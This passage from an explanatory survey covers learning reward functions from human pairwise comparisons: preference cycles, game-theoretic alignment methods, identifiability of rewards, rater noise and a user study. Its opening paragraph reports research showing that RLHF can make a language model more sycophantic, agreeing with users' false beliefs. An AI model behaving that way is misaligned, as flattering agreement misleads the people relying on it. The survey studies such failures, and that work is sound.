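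Pooling comparisons from many raters does not remove a bias that most of them share. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse raters who favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They identify when the fitted reward takes on this bias and show that training on such a reward can make the language model agree with false beliefs more often.

### What a wrong model returns

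Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a general answer for data that no score can explain. With unlimited data, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ab}\; D\big(P(a \succ b)\,\big\|\,\hat P(a \succ b)\big)$$

where $P$ is the true probability, $\hat P$ is the probability under the Bradley–Terry model, and $w_{ab}$ is how often raters saw the pair. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The fit is therefore the closest Bradley–Terry model to the real preferences, and pairs that came up more often count for more.

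If some scores fit every pair exactly, the weights make no difference as long as the pairs connect all the options. Otherwise the weights can decide the result. In the cycle of gaits, suppose nobody compares C with A. Scores can then fit the other two pairs exactly, with A highest, B in the middle and C lowest. The model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although A actually wins only 33%. The top gait depends on which pair is missing. It is B if nobody compares A with B, and C if nobody compares B with C.

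The same can happen when raters see every pair but some gaits appear more often. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted reward depends on the policy that produced the data whenever the Bradley–Terry model is false. The reward ranks each option by its chance of beating a random draw from that policy. Suppose the robot currently uses gait A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. C has the highest win rate because it is often compared with A, which it beats. Training moves the policy towards C, so B has the highest win rate in the next round, and A after that.

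Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this loop for a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Let each option in a three-way cycle beat the next with probability $½ + a$. Let $b$ be the strength of each update, $\lambda$ the share of samples that come from the current policy, and $\alpha$ a number from 0 to 1 that says how closely the reference follows the current policy. The policy keeps oscillating if

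$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 b^2 \lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

For the gaits, $a$ is 1/6. If all samples come from the current policy and the reference stays fixed, the loop oscillates only when $b$ is above 10.4. With $\alpha = 0.9$, that threshold falls to 4.5. Mixing in older data and keeping the reference fixed both make the loop more stable. Fresh comparisons can correct a reward model, as the 2017 experiments showed, but they cannot settle a cycle.

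The choice of pairs can also help. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed way of sampling pairs always ranks the Condorcet winner first, but that for any given set of preferences with such a winner, some way of sampling does. That way of sampling shows better options more often. In the example where B is the Borda winner, fewer comparisons with C would remove B's advantage.

The Bradley–Terry model can fit comparisons well even if raters do not judge by a score. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds exactly whenever the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two separate sources, such as a strong language model and a weak one. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the strong model and its probability under the weak one. The Bradley–Terry model therefore fits pairs built this way, whatever people would have preferred.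 For data from real judgements, *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a statistical test of whether any set of scores could have produced the data.

### Learning a preference function and playing a game

Munos and colleagues replace the score with a network that reads a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. With enough data, the network can represent a cycle of preferences, because its estimate for one pair doesn't constrain its estimates for others. In the ideal case, the estimates also don't depend on how often each pair appears, but with limited data they are worse for rare pairs.

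A preference function does not say which answer is best, so the agent needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Choosing a policy can be treated as a game in which two players each pick one, and the player whose answers raters prefer wins. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The equilibrium policy is called the von Neumann winner.

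If two copies of a policy simply train against each other, they may circle around the solution without reaching it. The algorithm of Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD, therefore changes the opponent. One answer comes from the current policy and the other from a blend of that policy and the original model. The preference network estimates the chance that the first answer wins, and this chance serves as the reward. In the version for a small set of answers, each update is

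$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\; e^{\eta\, P(y \,\succ\, \bar\pi_t)}$$

where $\bar\pi_t$ is the blend and $\eta$ the size of the step. An answer becomes more probable if it tends to beat the blend. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to the solution of a game with a penalty for leaving the original model. After $T$ steps, its divergence from that solution is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty.

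Munos and colleagues tested a version for language models on summarising online posts, with another language model as the judge. The best variant trained against a blend of itself and a small share of the original model. It beat a model trained on a standard learned reward 60% of the time. Against the same model, a variant trained by plain self-play won 49% of the time, and one trained only against the original model won 15%. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison with the standard method is not quite fair, because the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality. They present the experiment as a demonstration that the method works in practice.

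They also argue that the game's solution reflects differences between people. In one of their examples, three types of rater make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, and their combined preferences form a cycle. A policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives the same answer, and a small shift in the population makes it switch completely to another. The game's solution gives the three answers 34%, 34% and 32% of the time, and these shares change only gradually as the population shifts.

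The protection is limited because, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves, without ties the solution mixes several answers only if there is no Condorcet winner. In the example with two options, the 60% who prefer A make it the Condorcet winner, so the game's solution is also A every time. Like the fitted score, this solution doesn't reflect the large gains the 40% would get from B.

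A design that needs less computation gives each answer a list of numbers and computes the preference for a pair from the two lists. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes such a model and separates preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. For example, if answer A has the numbers $(u_1, u_2)$ and answer B has $(v_1, v_2)$, the strength of the preference for A can be $u_1 v_2 - u_2 v_1$. Swapping the answers reverses its sign. If the lists for three answers are drawn as arrows of equal length, a third of a turn apart, each answer beats the next, and the last beats the first.

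Even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, maximising a score and maximising the chance of winning can lead to different policies. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers whose scores are 0, log 9 and log 2, and a constraint that forces the policy to give the first answer twice as often as the second. A policy that mixes only the first two has an average score of 0.73, and one that always gives the third scores 0.69. Yet the third answer beats the mixture with probability 50/99. The penalties that developers use to keep a language model close to its original behaviour can act like such a constraint.

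### Games over long runs

For language models, the game usually treats each answer as one action. A robot takes thousands of actions, and the best reply to an opponent's whole run may depend on everything that has happened so far. Colaço Carr and colleagues simplify the problem by comparing single steps, each a state-action pair. A preference margin $M$ measures how much better one step is than another, and is negative if the first step is worse. The margin between two policies is the average of $M$ over all pairs of steps, one from each policy, weighted by how often each step occurs in the long run.

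They prove that some policy that looks only at the current state is as good as any policy with memory, provided that every policy settles into a stable long-run pattern. Finding the exact solution is also no harder, in terms of broad complexity class, than solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are about a trillion policies that pick one fixed action in each state, but their method uses a system of only 101 variables.

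Large problems need an approximation, such as Hedged Policy Iteration. The agent runs its current policy and gives each step a reward equal to that step's average margin over the steps the policy usually takes. It then makes actions with good long-run results more likely, and repeats. Because the policy may cycle without converging, the basic algorithm returns a policy that behaves like the average of the policies from all rounds.

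Colaço Carr and colleagues tested it on 13 simulated robot tasks, most of them 2,048 steps long, and found that it generally learned faster than an earlier self-play method. But in 11 of the tasks the preferences came from an ordinary reward function, so only two involved cycles. In one of these, a two-legged robot had to do better on two of three features, and the best policy spends equal time on each feature. Formulas generated all the preferences in the main tests. Because the model compares single steps, it also ignores the order of events, like the additive view, unless the state records that order.

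### Several objectives at once

Raters sometimes cannot choose between two clips because each is better in a different way. Christiano and colleagues' system discarded such pairs. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) treat the inability to choose as information in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. Their raters can answer that the first clip is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or the two are incomparable.

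The model scores each clip separately on each objective, such as speed and safety, and then takes the difference between two clips' scores on each one. If one clip is better on both objectives, the rater will probably prefer it. If each clip is better on one objective, the two differences have opposite signs and spread apart, which makes a rating of "incomparable" more likely. The table shows the model's predictions for one choice of parameters.

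| Lead of the first clip (speed, safety) | Most probable answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | first is better | 88% |
| 0, 0 | equally good | 35% |
| 3, −3 | incomparable | 95% |

A model with one score could only call the last pair a tie, although the clips are very different.

The extra detail makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in these extreme cases has a convex loss, so training may stop at a poor solution. The loss is not convex because of a symmetry in the answers. When one clip is faster and the other is safer, the answer is "incomparable" whichever clip is the faster one, so the learner cannot tell from that answer which is which. The designer must also know how many objectives there are.

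The result is a set of policies, the Pareto front, in which no policy can be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. The designer still has to choose among them, but can weigh speed against safety after seeing what each choice would mean, whereas a single score fixes that trade-off during training.

### The case for keeping one score

Defenders of a single score can accept that majority cycles are possible but deny that they matter much. If three raters rank three answers at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations, about 6%, produce a cycle. Cycles become much more likely with many answers. Liu and colleagues prove that with at least three raters and randomly drawn rankings, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows, even if some rankings are more likely than others. A cycle among poor answers does no harm if raters agree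 on the best one. But they also show that a Condorcet winner, an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others, becomes unlikely, which is more worrying. With three raters, the chance of one is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers. This result depends on rankings staying fairly random, and people may agree much more closely when some answers are plainly bad.

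Measured rates of cycles are hard to interpret because random answers also produce cycles. If a rater compares three equally good options by tossing a coin once for each pair, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were least transitive when the three models it was comparing were of similar quality. Noise would produce the same pattern, although GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements did not show it. The order of the answers can also affect judgements, so *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) varies it when testing for cycles.

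More capable language models seem to be more consistent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found that the probability of a cycle fell with capability on a set of questions from Quora, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that strongly favoured one position. On a second set, of professional tasks, no clear trend remained after the same exclusion. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that cycles may arise from a mixture of several consistent orderings within one model, similar to the disagreement among the three raters about gaits.

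Chen and colleagues also found few cycles. They built preferences from human scores for language-model answers, picking a random criterion, such as helpfulness, for each pair. This should encourage cycles, yet only 118 cases were cyclic, while 4,924 fitted a clear order. Because the preferences were constructed, these figures don't measure how often people contradict themselves. The results for language models also don't show how often people's comparisons of robot clips form cycles. Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long studied whether individuals have intransitive preferences at all.

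The strength of a cycle matters too. If each option beats the next only 51% of the time, it matters little which one is chosen. Even in the stronger cycle of gaits, equal scores are reasonable because every option wins half its comparisons. This defence of a single score is weaker when raters see some pairs more often than others, since the fitted model can then score one gait clearly higher just because of how the pairs were sampled.

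A score is also convenient. To pick the best of 16 answers, a reward model needs 16 evaluations, while a network that takes two answers as input needs 120 to compare every pair. A developer can also check which answers or steps score highly and reuse the reward model to train another policy. A preference function can support similar checks, but its output for an answer always depends on the alternative.

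Games are also harder to solve, because the opponent changes while the policy learns. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) is one of several later algorithms for the game with a penalty. Most theory still uses a function of the difference between two scores. Kaufmann and colleagues say this often simplifies derivations but imposes transitivity. Developers can judge pairs without solving a game by turning the results into ordinary rewards, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-Cascade 2.

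## What unlimited comparisons can determine about the reward

Several reward functions may fit all of a rater's answers equally well, even if the answers come from one hidden reward function, the learner knows the formula that connects the answers to that function, and it can request unlimited comparisons. An agent trained on one of the functions that fit may behave badly.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Unlimited comparisons may determine the reward function itself, so that only the true one fits, or only the optimal policies, so that every reward function that fits has the same optimal policies as the true one. Determining the optimal policies is enough for training an agent, and Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons determine at least these.

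Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what many kinds of data can determine about a reward function. For each kind, they list the changes to the reward function that would leave the data unchanged and the changes that would leave the optimal policies unchanged. If every change on the first list is also on the second, the data are sufficient for finding an optimal policy.

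### Changes that leave the best behaviour alone

The most important of these changes is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Suppose a robot can go straight from a start state to a goal and earn 5, or go through a middle state and earn 0 on the first step and 10 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route returns 5 and the detour returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the detour is better.

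Potential shaping gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential must be 0 in any state where the run ends. Suppose the potential is 10 in the middle state and 0 in the other two.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to goal | 5 | 5 + 0 − 0 = 5 |
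| Start to middle | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Middle to goal | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

The detour's reward now comes on its first step instead of its second, but the two routes still return 9 and 5. The robot gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 when it enters the middle state and loses 10 one step later, which discounting reduces to 9. Along any trajectory, every potential except the starting state's cancels in this way. If the starting state had a potential of 2, both routes would return 2 less, and the detour would still be better by 4.

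Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is also harmless. Doubling them gives returns of 18 and 10.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged only in some tasks. If a task never ends, every policy gains the same amount, and the change is potential shaping with the same potential in every state. If a run can end early, the constant changes the value of a long run more than that of a short one. Subtracting 5 from every reward in the example gives the direct route a value of 0 and the detour −5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5, so the direct route becomes better.

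### What each kind of comparison leaves open

Skalse and colleagues apply the standard formula to discounted sums of rewards and assume that the learner knows the discount factor and the rationality parameter $\beta$. The table shows which reward functions $R'$ fit unlimited answers as well as the true reward $R$ does, where $c$ is any positive number. The answers also never determine the rewards for steps that cannot occur or, if the rater sees only full trajectories, for steps that no run can reach.

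| What the rater compares | Rewards that fit equally well | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length, with errors | $R' = R$ | Yes |
| Full trajectories, with errors | $R' = R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, with $\Phi$ equal in all start states | Yes |
| Segments of any length, without errors | At least $R' = cR$; at most $R' = f(R)$, with $f$ increasing and $f(0) = 0$ | Not always |
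| Full trajectories, without errors | At least $R' = cR + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, with $\Phi$ equal in all start states | Not always |
| Lotteries over full trajectories | Exactly $R' = cR + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, with $\Phi$ equal in all start states | Yes |

The proof of the first result takes one line. An empty segment, in which the robot has not yet done anything, has a return of 0. If the rater prefers a single step to the empty segment with probability $p$, the reward for that step must be

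$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a step that wins 73% of these comparisons has a reward of 1. Repeating this for every possible step gives the whole reward function.

For full trajectories, the learner picks one trajectory as a reference and works out from the error rates how far every other return lies above or below it. The reference's own return remains unknown, so two reward functions that fit the comparisons can give returns that differ by a constant. All trajectories that reach a given state by the same steps share the reward for those steps, so the two functions must also differ by a fixed amount on every continuation from that state. This amount depends only on the state, and it is the potential that turns one function into the other. In the example, the original and shaped rewards give the same answers for full trajectories, but the first steps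 are worth 0 and 5 under one and 9 and 5 under the other. A rater's comparison of those steps would show which of the two rewards is right.

The potential must be equal in all start states only because raters compare trajectories that begin in different start states. In language-model training, both answers respond to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt doesn't change any comparison, and the constant can differ between prompts. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains how direct preference optimisation relies on this. The reward corresponding to a policy includes a term that sums over all possible answers to the prompt. This term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when they are compared.

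If the rater makes no errors, the answers give only a ranking of the trajectories, and how much this ranking reveals about the reward depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and $1+\gamma$. Taking the first action twice gives the same discounted return as taking the second once, so a tie between the two determines the ratio of the rewards. In another of their environments, only the first step earns a reward, so any positive reward for that step produces the same ranking.

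A lottery here is a choice between chances, such as a 50% chance of each of two trajectories or a third for certain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that consistent choices of this sort determine a person's values up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. Skalse and colleagues show that adding a constant to the returns corresponds to potential shaping in which all initial states have the same potential.

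### Why errors help in theory

A rater who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who does not, because the size of a reward difference affects how often the rater gets it wrong. A perfect rater always prefers a reward of 2 over 1 and a reward of 200 over 1, so their choices don't show how large the difference is.

The sizes of differences in reward matter when outcomes depend on chance. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The risky action is the better choice if the prize is 11, since it then gains 0.5 on average, but not if the prize is 9, since it then loses 0.5 on average. In both cases, a rater who compares outcomes without error prefers winning to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to losing, so the learner can't work out which action to take from any number of these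 comparisons.

The two cases differ when the rater makes errors. At $\beta = 1$, the rater wrongly prefers the safe outcome to winning once in about 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and once in about 8,000 if it is 9. The learner can tell these rates apart in principle, but it would need tens of thousands of answers about a single pair. It would also have to rule out other kinds of mistake. If the rater also answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the error rates become 5.002% and 5.011%, and the learner needs about 20 million comparisons for the gap to be twice the typical sampling error.

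A less reliable rater would make the two error rates much easier to tell apart. At $\beta = 0.1$, they are 25% and 29%, and about 500 comparisons would distinguish them to the same standard. The most informative pairs are therefore those where the rater's choice often varies.

Skalse and colleagues warn that their results rely very heavily on the exact form of the noise. Thurstone's normal curve fits most data about as well as the logistic curve, but it predicts far fewer errors when the rewards differ greatly. Where the logistic curve predicts one error in 60,000, a normal curve scaled to match it for close pairs predicts about one in 20 billion. A learner that assumes the wrong curve will misjudge large differences in reward, however many comparisons it has.

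*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that real datasets usually contain each pair of answers only once, so they seldom provide error rates for single pairs. A reward model has to estimate how decisive a preference is by generalising from other pairs. When nearly everyone agrees, even exact frequencies would provide little information about how much better one answer is. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly every rater prefers the corrected version in both cases, so the formula would treat the two improvements as about equally important.

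They prove that no method that learns only which answer won can always find the best language model among those available. For example, one model might fix a medical error worth 100 units on one prompt, while another makes improvements worth 0.2 units on each of two prompts. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far better overall. They propose asking raters how much they would pay for the better answer. Five people did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took 6–10% longer than just choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with a squared error 56% lower than a model trained on choices alone. This shows that the amounts contain some signal, but the test favors the model trained to predict them.

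Learning only which preferences are stronger can be enough to decide whether to take the risky action. It is worth taking if winning is further above the safe outcome than losing is below it, so a rater can settle the matter with one answer about which of these two preferences is stronger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks preferences by strength without asking raters extra questions. It uses signs of strength such as response time, because people usually answer faster when their preference is strong. Some people are slower than others, so the method ranks comparisons only within groups, such as the answers of one rater. With simulated choices and response times, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as the standard method to reach the same performance.

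### When all segments have the same length

Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of segments determine the reward completely, but Knox and colleagues prove that the partial-return model can fail to identify even the optimal policies. The results differ because Skalse and colleagues let the rater see segments of any length, including zero, while Knox and colleagues assume that all segments have the same length, as they do in most real systems.

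When the compared segments have equal lengths, the comparisons cannot determine the reward's zero point, as with learned advantages. Suppose an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, where the run ends. Adding 2 to every reward turns this loss into a gain of 1 per step. The total for every ten-step segment rises by 20, so the difference between any two stays the same, and so does every predicted answer. But the agent now earns more the longer it stays away from the goal, so the best policy is never to reach it. Noise in the answers does not help distinguish the two reward functions, because the error rates are identical under both. Knox and colleagues report that this problem affected their own experiments dramatically.

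Comparing a one-step segment with a two-step segment would resolve this ambiguity. The shorter segment is better if each step has a reward of −1, and the longer one is better if each has a reward of +1. In practice, raters might find it strange to compare a clip with a shorter one, and even stranger to compare it with no clip at all. Letting some clips run past the end of the episode, the remedy for learned advantages, is more natural. Full trajectories already do this, so comparing them identifies the optimal policies even in tasks that can end early. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens in general when segments have a minimum or maximum length.

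Comparisons of fixed-length segments can also fail to identify the best behavior when nothing is random. Suppose a robot can leave a building by one jump with a reward of −3 or by two ordinary steps. If each step has a reward of −1, the two steps total −2 and are better than the jump. If each step has a reward of −2, they total −4 and the jump is better. In both cases one ordinary step has a higher reward than the jump, so a rater who compares single actions without error gives the same answers. Comparing segments of two actions would reveal the difference, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar example with a longer detour for any fixed length.

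The discount factor may also be unknown. In the three-state example, noisy comparisons of single steps might reveal that the direct route earns 5 and the detour earns 0 and then 10. The detour is better if the discount factor is 0.9, which makes it worth 9, but worse if the discount factor is 0.4, which makes it worth 4. The comparisons come out the same in both cases because a single step contains nothing to discount. Knox and colleagues note that language-model training uses single-step segments. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the learner knows the discount factor.

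### What judgements of regret determine

None of these failures affects a rater who judges by segment regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of optimal ones. The proof by Knox and colleagues that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the optimal policies has four steps:

1. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal.
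2. With unlimited answers, the learner knows which segment in each pair wins more than half the time. It can therefore find the segments that no other segment beats, and these have zero regret.
3. Every optimal action appears in at least one of these segments, and no other action does. Together they show which actions are optimal in each state.
4. Any reward function that fits the answers must put the same segments at the top, so it has the same optimal actions and the same optimal policies.

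The argument requires only that the segment with lower regret wins more than half the time and that equal regret produces an even split, so it works with or without errors and with any form of noise. A rater who judges by regret gives equal credit for winning and losing the gamble, as with the lottery ticket. If the prize is 11, the rater prefers either outcome to the safe action, and if it is 9, the rater prefers the safe action to both. In the three-state example, the rater prefers the first step of the detour to the direct route with a discount factor of 0.9 and the reverse with 0.4, so the answers also provide the information that was missing because of the discount factor.

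The theorem still assumes that raters recognise optimal behaviour and ignore luck. If a rater prefers a gamble that wins to one that loses, the outcomes are ranked as in the partial-return model, and the learner again cannot tell whether the gamble is worth taking. The theorem also assumes that the learner can calculate regret exactly and that the data include every possible pair of segments. It therefore gives more support for choosing raters who understand the task than for expecting comparisons to reveal the goal.

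Such a rater reveals more about the best behaviour than about the reward. If the noise follows the logistic formula, the error rates determine the advantage of every action. Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping does not change these advantages, so they cannot distinguish the original reward in the three-state example from the shaped one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem for demonstrations from an expert who acts well but sometimes makes mistakes.

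### Raters of unknown reliability

The learner rarely knows the rationality parameter $\beta$. With a single rater, it can still identify the optimal policies, because an unknown $\beta$ leaves only the scale of the rewards undetermined. In the gamble with a prize of 11, for example, the reward gap is 11 units between winning and the safe option, and 10 units between the safe option and losing. The log-odds of the rater's answers are therefore 10% larger for the first gap, whatever the value of $\beta$.

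The scale of the reward matters when it is combined with another term, such as the penalty that keeps a language model close to the original. Suppose the original model gives two answers with equal probability and their scores differ by 1. With a penalty of strength 1, the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. Doubling the learned scores raises this to 88%, although they fit the comparisons equally well.

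A wrong value of $\beta$ can also make the learner choose worse questions. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested learners that used either the correct value or a default one, both to choose questions and to interpret the answers. Using the correct value was particularly important for choosing questions.

The noise may also differ between items. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer from a language model an average quality and a spread. Adding the same amount to every average, or multiplying all averages and spreads by the same positive number, leaves the comparison probabilities unchanged. To fix the shift and scale, the method also collects judgements of whether each answer's quality exceeds a lower threshold and a higher one. If quality is normally distributed, and 84% of judgements put an answer above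 1 and 50% put it above 2, its average is 2 and its spread is about 1.

With several raters, some may be more reliable than others. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that the learner knows each rater's $\beta$ in advance. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, estimate it from the answers and allow it to be negative. Rater $k$ prefers trajectory $A$ with probability

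$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R_A - R_B)}}$$

A rater with $\alpha_k = 0$ answers at random. A rater with a negative $\alpha_k$ tends to pick the worse trajectory, but the learner can still use these answers by reversing them.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that unlimited answers determine the rewards and the trust parameters up to

$$R' = aR + b, \qquad \alpha_k' = \alpha_k / a$$

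for any $a$ other than zero. This requires that comparisons connect all the trajectories, and that the raters are linked by pairs that two of them have both judged. Setting the largest trust parameter to 1 or −1 fixes the scale, but the sign of $a$ stays open. If one rater always prefers the fast gait and another always prefers the slow one, the learner cannot tell which of them to reverse. Choosing wrongly gives a policy that pursues the opposite of the goal.

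Only an assumption about the raters can determine the sign of the reward. Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable raters outnumber reversed ones. Training starts with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every rater, so the majority sets the direction of the first update. In simulations with three reliable raters and one reversed rater, starting this way found the correct sign in all 200 runs, while starting from large random rewards found it in 36%. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, the method chose the wrong sign every time. It also cannot distinguish a malicious rater from an honest one with the opposite taste.

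If the learner does not know who gave which answer, it can determine even less. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices determine only the average preference for each pair. An even split, for example, has at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Raters who choose "no preference" if allowed |
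|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater's preference varies at random | 50% | 50% | None |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | None |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | All |

Asking the same person twice detects lasting differences between raters, and allowing "no preference" detects hidden ties. A learner needs both to tell noise, lasting differences and ties apart. Each calls for a different response: averaging out the noise, training different policies for different people, or asking a better question. The theory of noisy comparisons treats an even split as evidence that two rewards are equal, but when the split comes from lasting differences, every rater may have a strong preference.

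Siththaranjan and colleagues found that comparisons can also fail to determine the average reward across raters, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends this result to methods that train a policy directly on anonymous comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi describe a further result that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the types of rater in a population, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers.

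### Using the reward in a new environment

A reward function that gives the right policy in one environment may fail in another. Suppose a robot in a simulator slips on half of its steps across a wet floor. One reward function gives 0 whether the robot slips or not, and another gives 100 for slipping and −100 for staying upright. Both average 0 per step, so they have the same optimal policies in the simulator. On a real floor where the robot slips on only 10% of its steps, the second function averages 10 − 90 = −80 per step, and the robot will avoid the floor or try to fall.

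Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data determine only the average reward of each action, and the probabilities of an action's outcomes change in the new environment, then reward functions that fit the data can give that action any average reward there. This result applies to expert demonstrations and to judgements of regret. Noisy comparisons of segments avoid the problem in theory, because they determine the rewards for slipping and for staying upright separately.

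The proof assumes that the reward depends on the next state. Many reward models take only the current state and the action as input, which rules out this example but allows another. Suppose a learner in the three-state task has compared only full trajectories and has settled on the shaped reward, which gives 9 for heading towards the middle state. In the new environment, a locked door blocks the way, and each attempt leaves the robot at the start. Under the true reward, an attempt gives 0, so the robot should take the direct route for 5. Under the learned reward, each attempt still gives 9, so the robot will push against the door forever, for a return of 90. An agent that acts on learned advantages makes the same mistake, because the advantages from the original environment are 0 for heading towards the middle and −4 for the direct route.

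A reward model that also reads the next state can tell a failed attempt from a successful one. But if the door was never locked during training, the comparisons don't determine the reward for a failed attempt. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments, since most kinds of data from a single environment leave the reward similarly ambiguous. With the door locked, a few comparisons between a robot that keeps pushing and one that takes the direct route would rule out the reward of 9.

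## Which model fits the answers people give

The proof about regret helps in practice only if people judge by regret. Researchers can test this only if they know the rater's reward function, because they need it to calculate a clip's sum of rewards or its regret. Knox and colleagues (2022) therefore taught people a reward function before asking them for comparisons.

### The delivery task

Raters watched a van on a map of 10 by 10 squares. Reaching the destination adds 50 to the van's score and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the run. Each move subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1 more. The designers wanted people to spot bad driving easily but have trouble finding the best route from most squares. This puts the regret model at a disadvantage because it assumes that raters know the best route.

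The instructions described the rewards as dollars and the goal as making the most money. People drove the van themselves on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then twice on the map used in the test. After that, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers. They recruited 143 people online, then removed 58 who did badly in a quiz about the rules and 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one at least once. The remaining 50 people made 1,812 comparisons.

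Knox and colleagues gave each formula the true rewards and fitted only their scale. They then measured the loss on comparisons left out of the fitting. The last column of the table converts the loss into the probability that a model typically assigned to the rater's actual answer.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Segment regret | 0.57 | 56% |
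| Start value, partial return and end value, with fitted weights | 0.55 | 58% |

Compared with guessing, regret improved the fit by 0.12 and partial return improved it by 0.07. The probabilities are low partly because the researchers chose many pairs on which the two formulas disagree, and partly because an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under any formula.

The last model in the table reduces to the others for certain weights on the start value, the partial return and the end value. Weights of −1, 1 and 1 give regret, and weights of 0, 1 and 0 give partial return. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People thus gave the end value nearly full weight and the start value about half. Their answers fall midway between regret and bootstrapped return, which omits the start value. When Knox and colleagues learned rewards with a formula that omits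 the start value, the results were no better than with regret.

Another test used only pairs with the same gap between the two clips' reward sums. If the first clip earns exactly 1 less than the second, partial return predicts the same split of answers for every pair. But people chose the first clip more often the more it improved the van's position, with a correlation of about 0.3. The same held when the gap was 2. This is the most direct evidence against pure partial return, because it does not depend on the logistic curve. Any other rule based only on the difference between the sums would also fail.

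The choice of formula mattered less for the learned behaviour with enough data. Knox and colleagues split the comparisons into smaller training sets and learned a reward function from each. With 18 to 91 comparisons, the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving, though the driving learned with the regret formula usually scored slightly higher.

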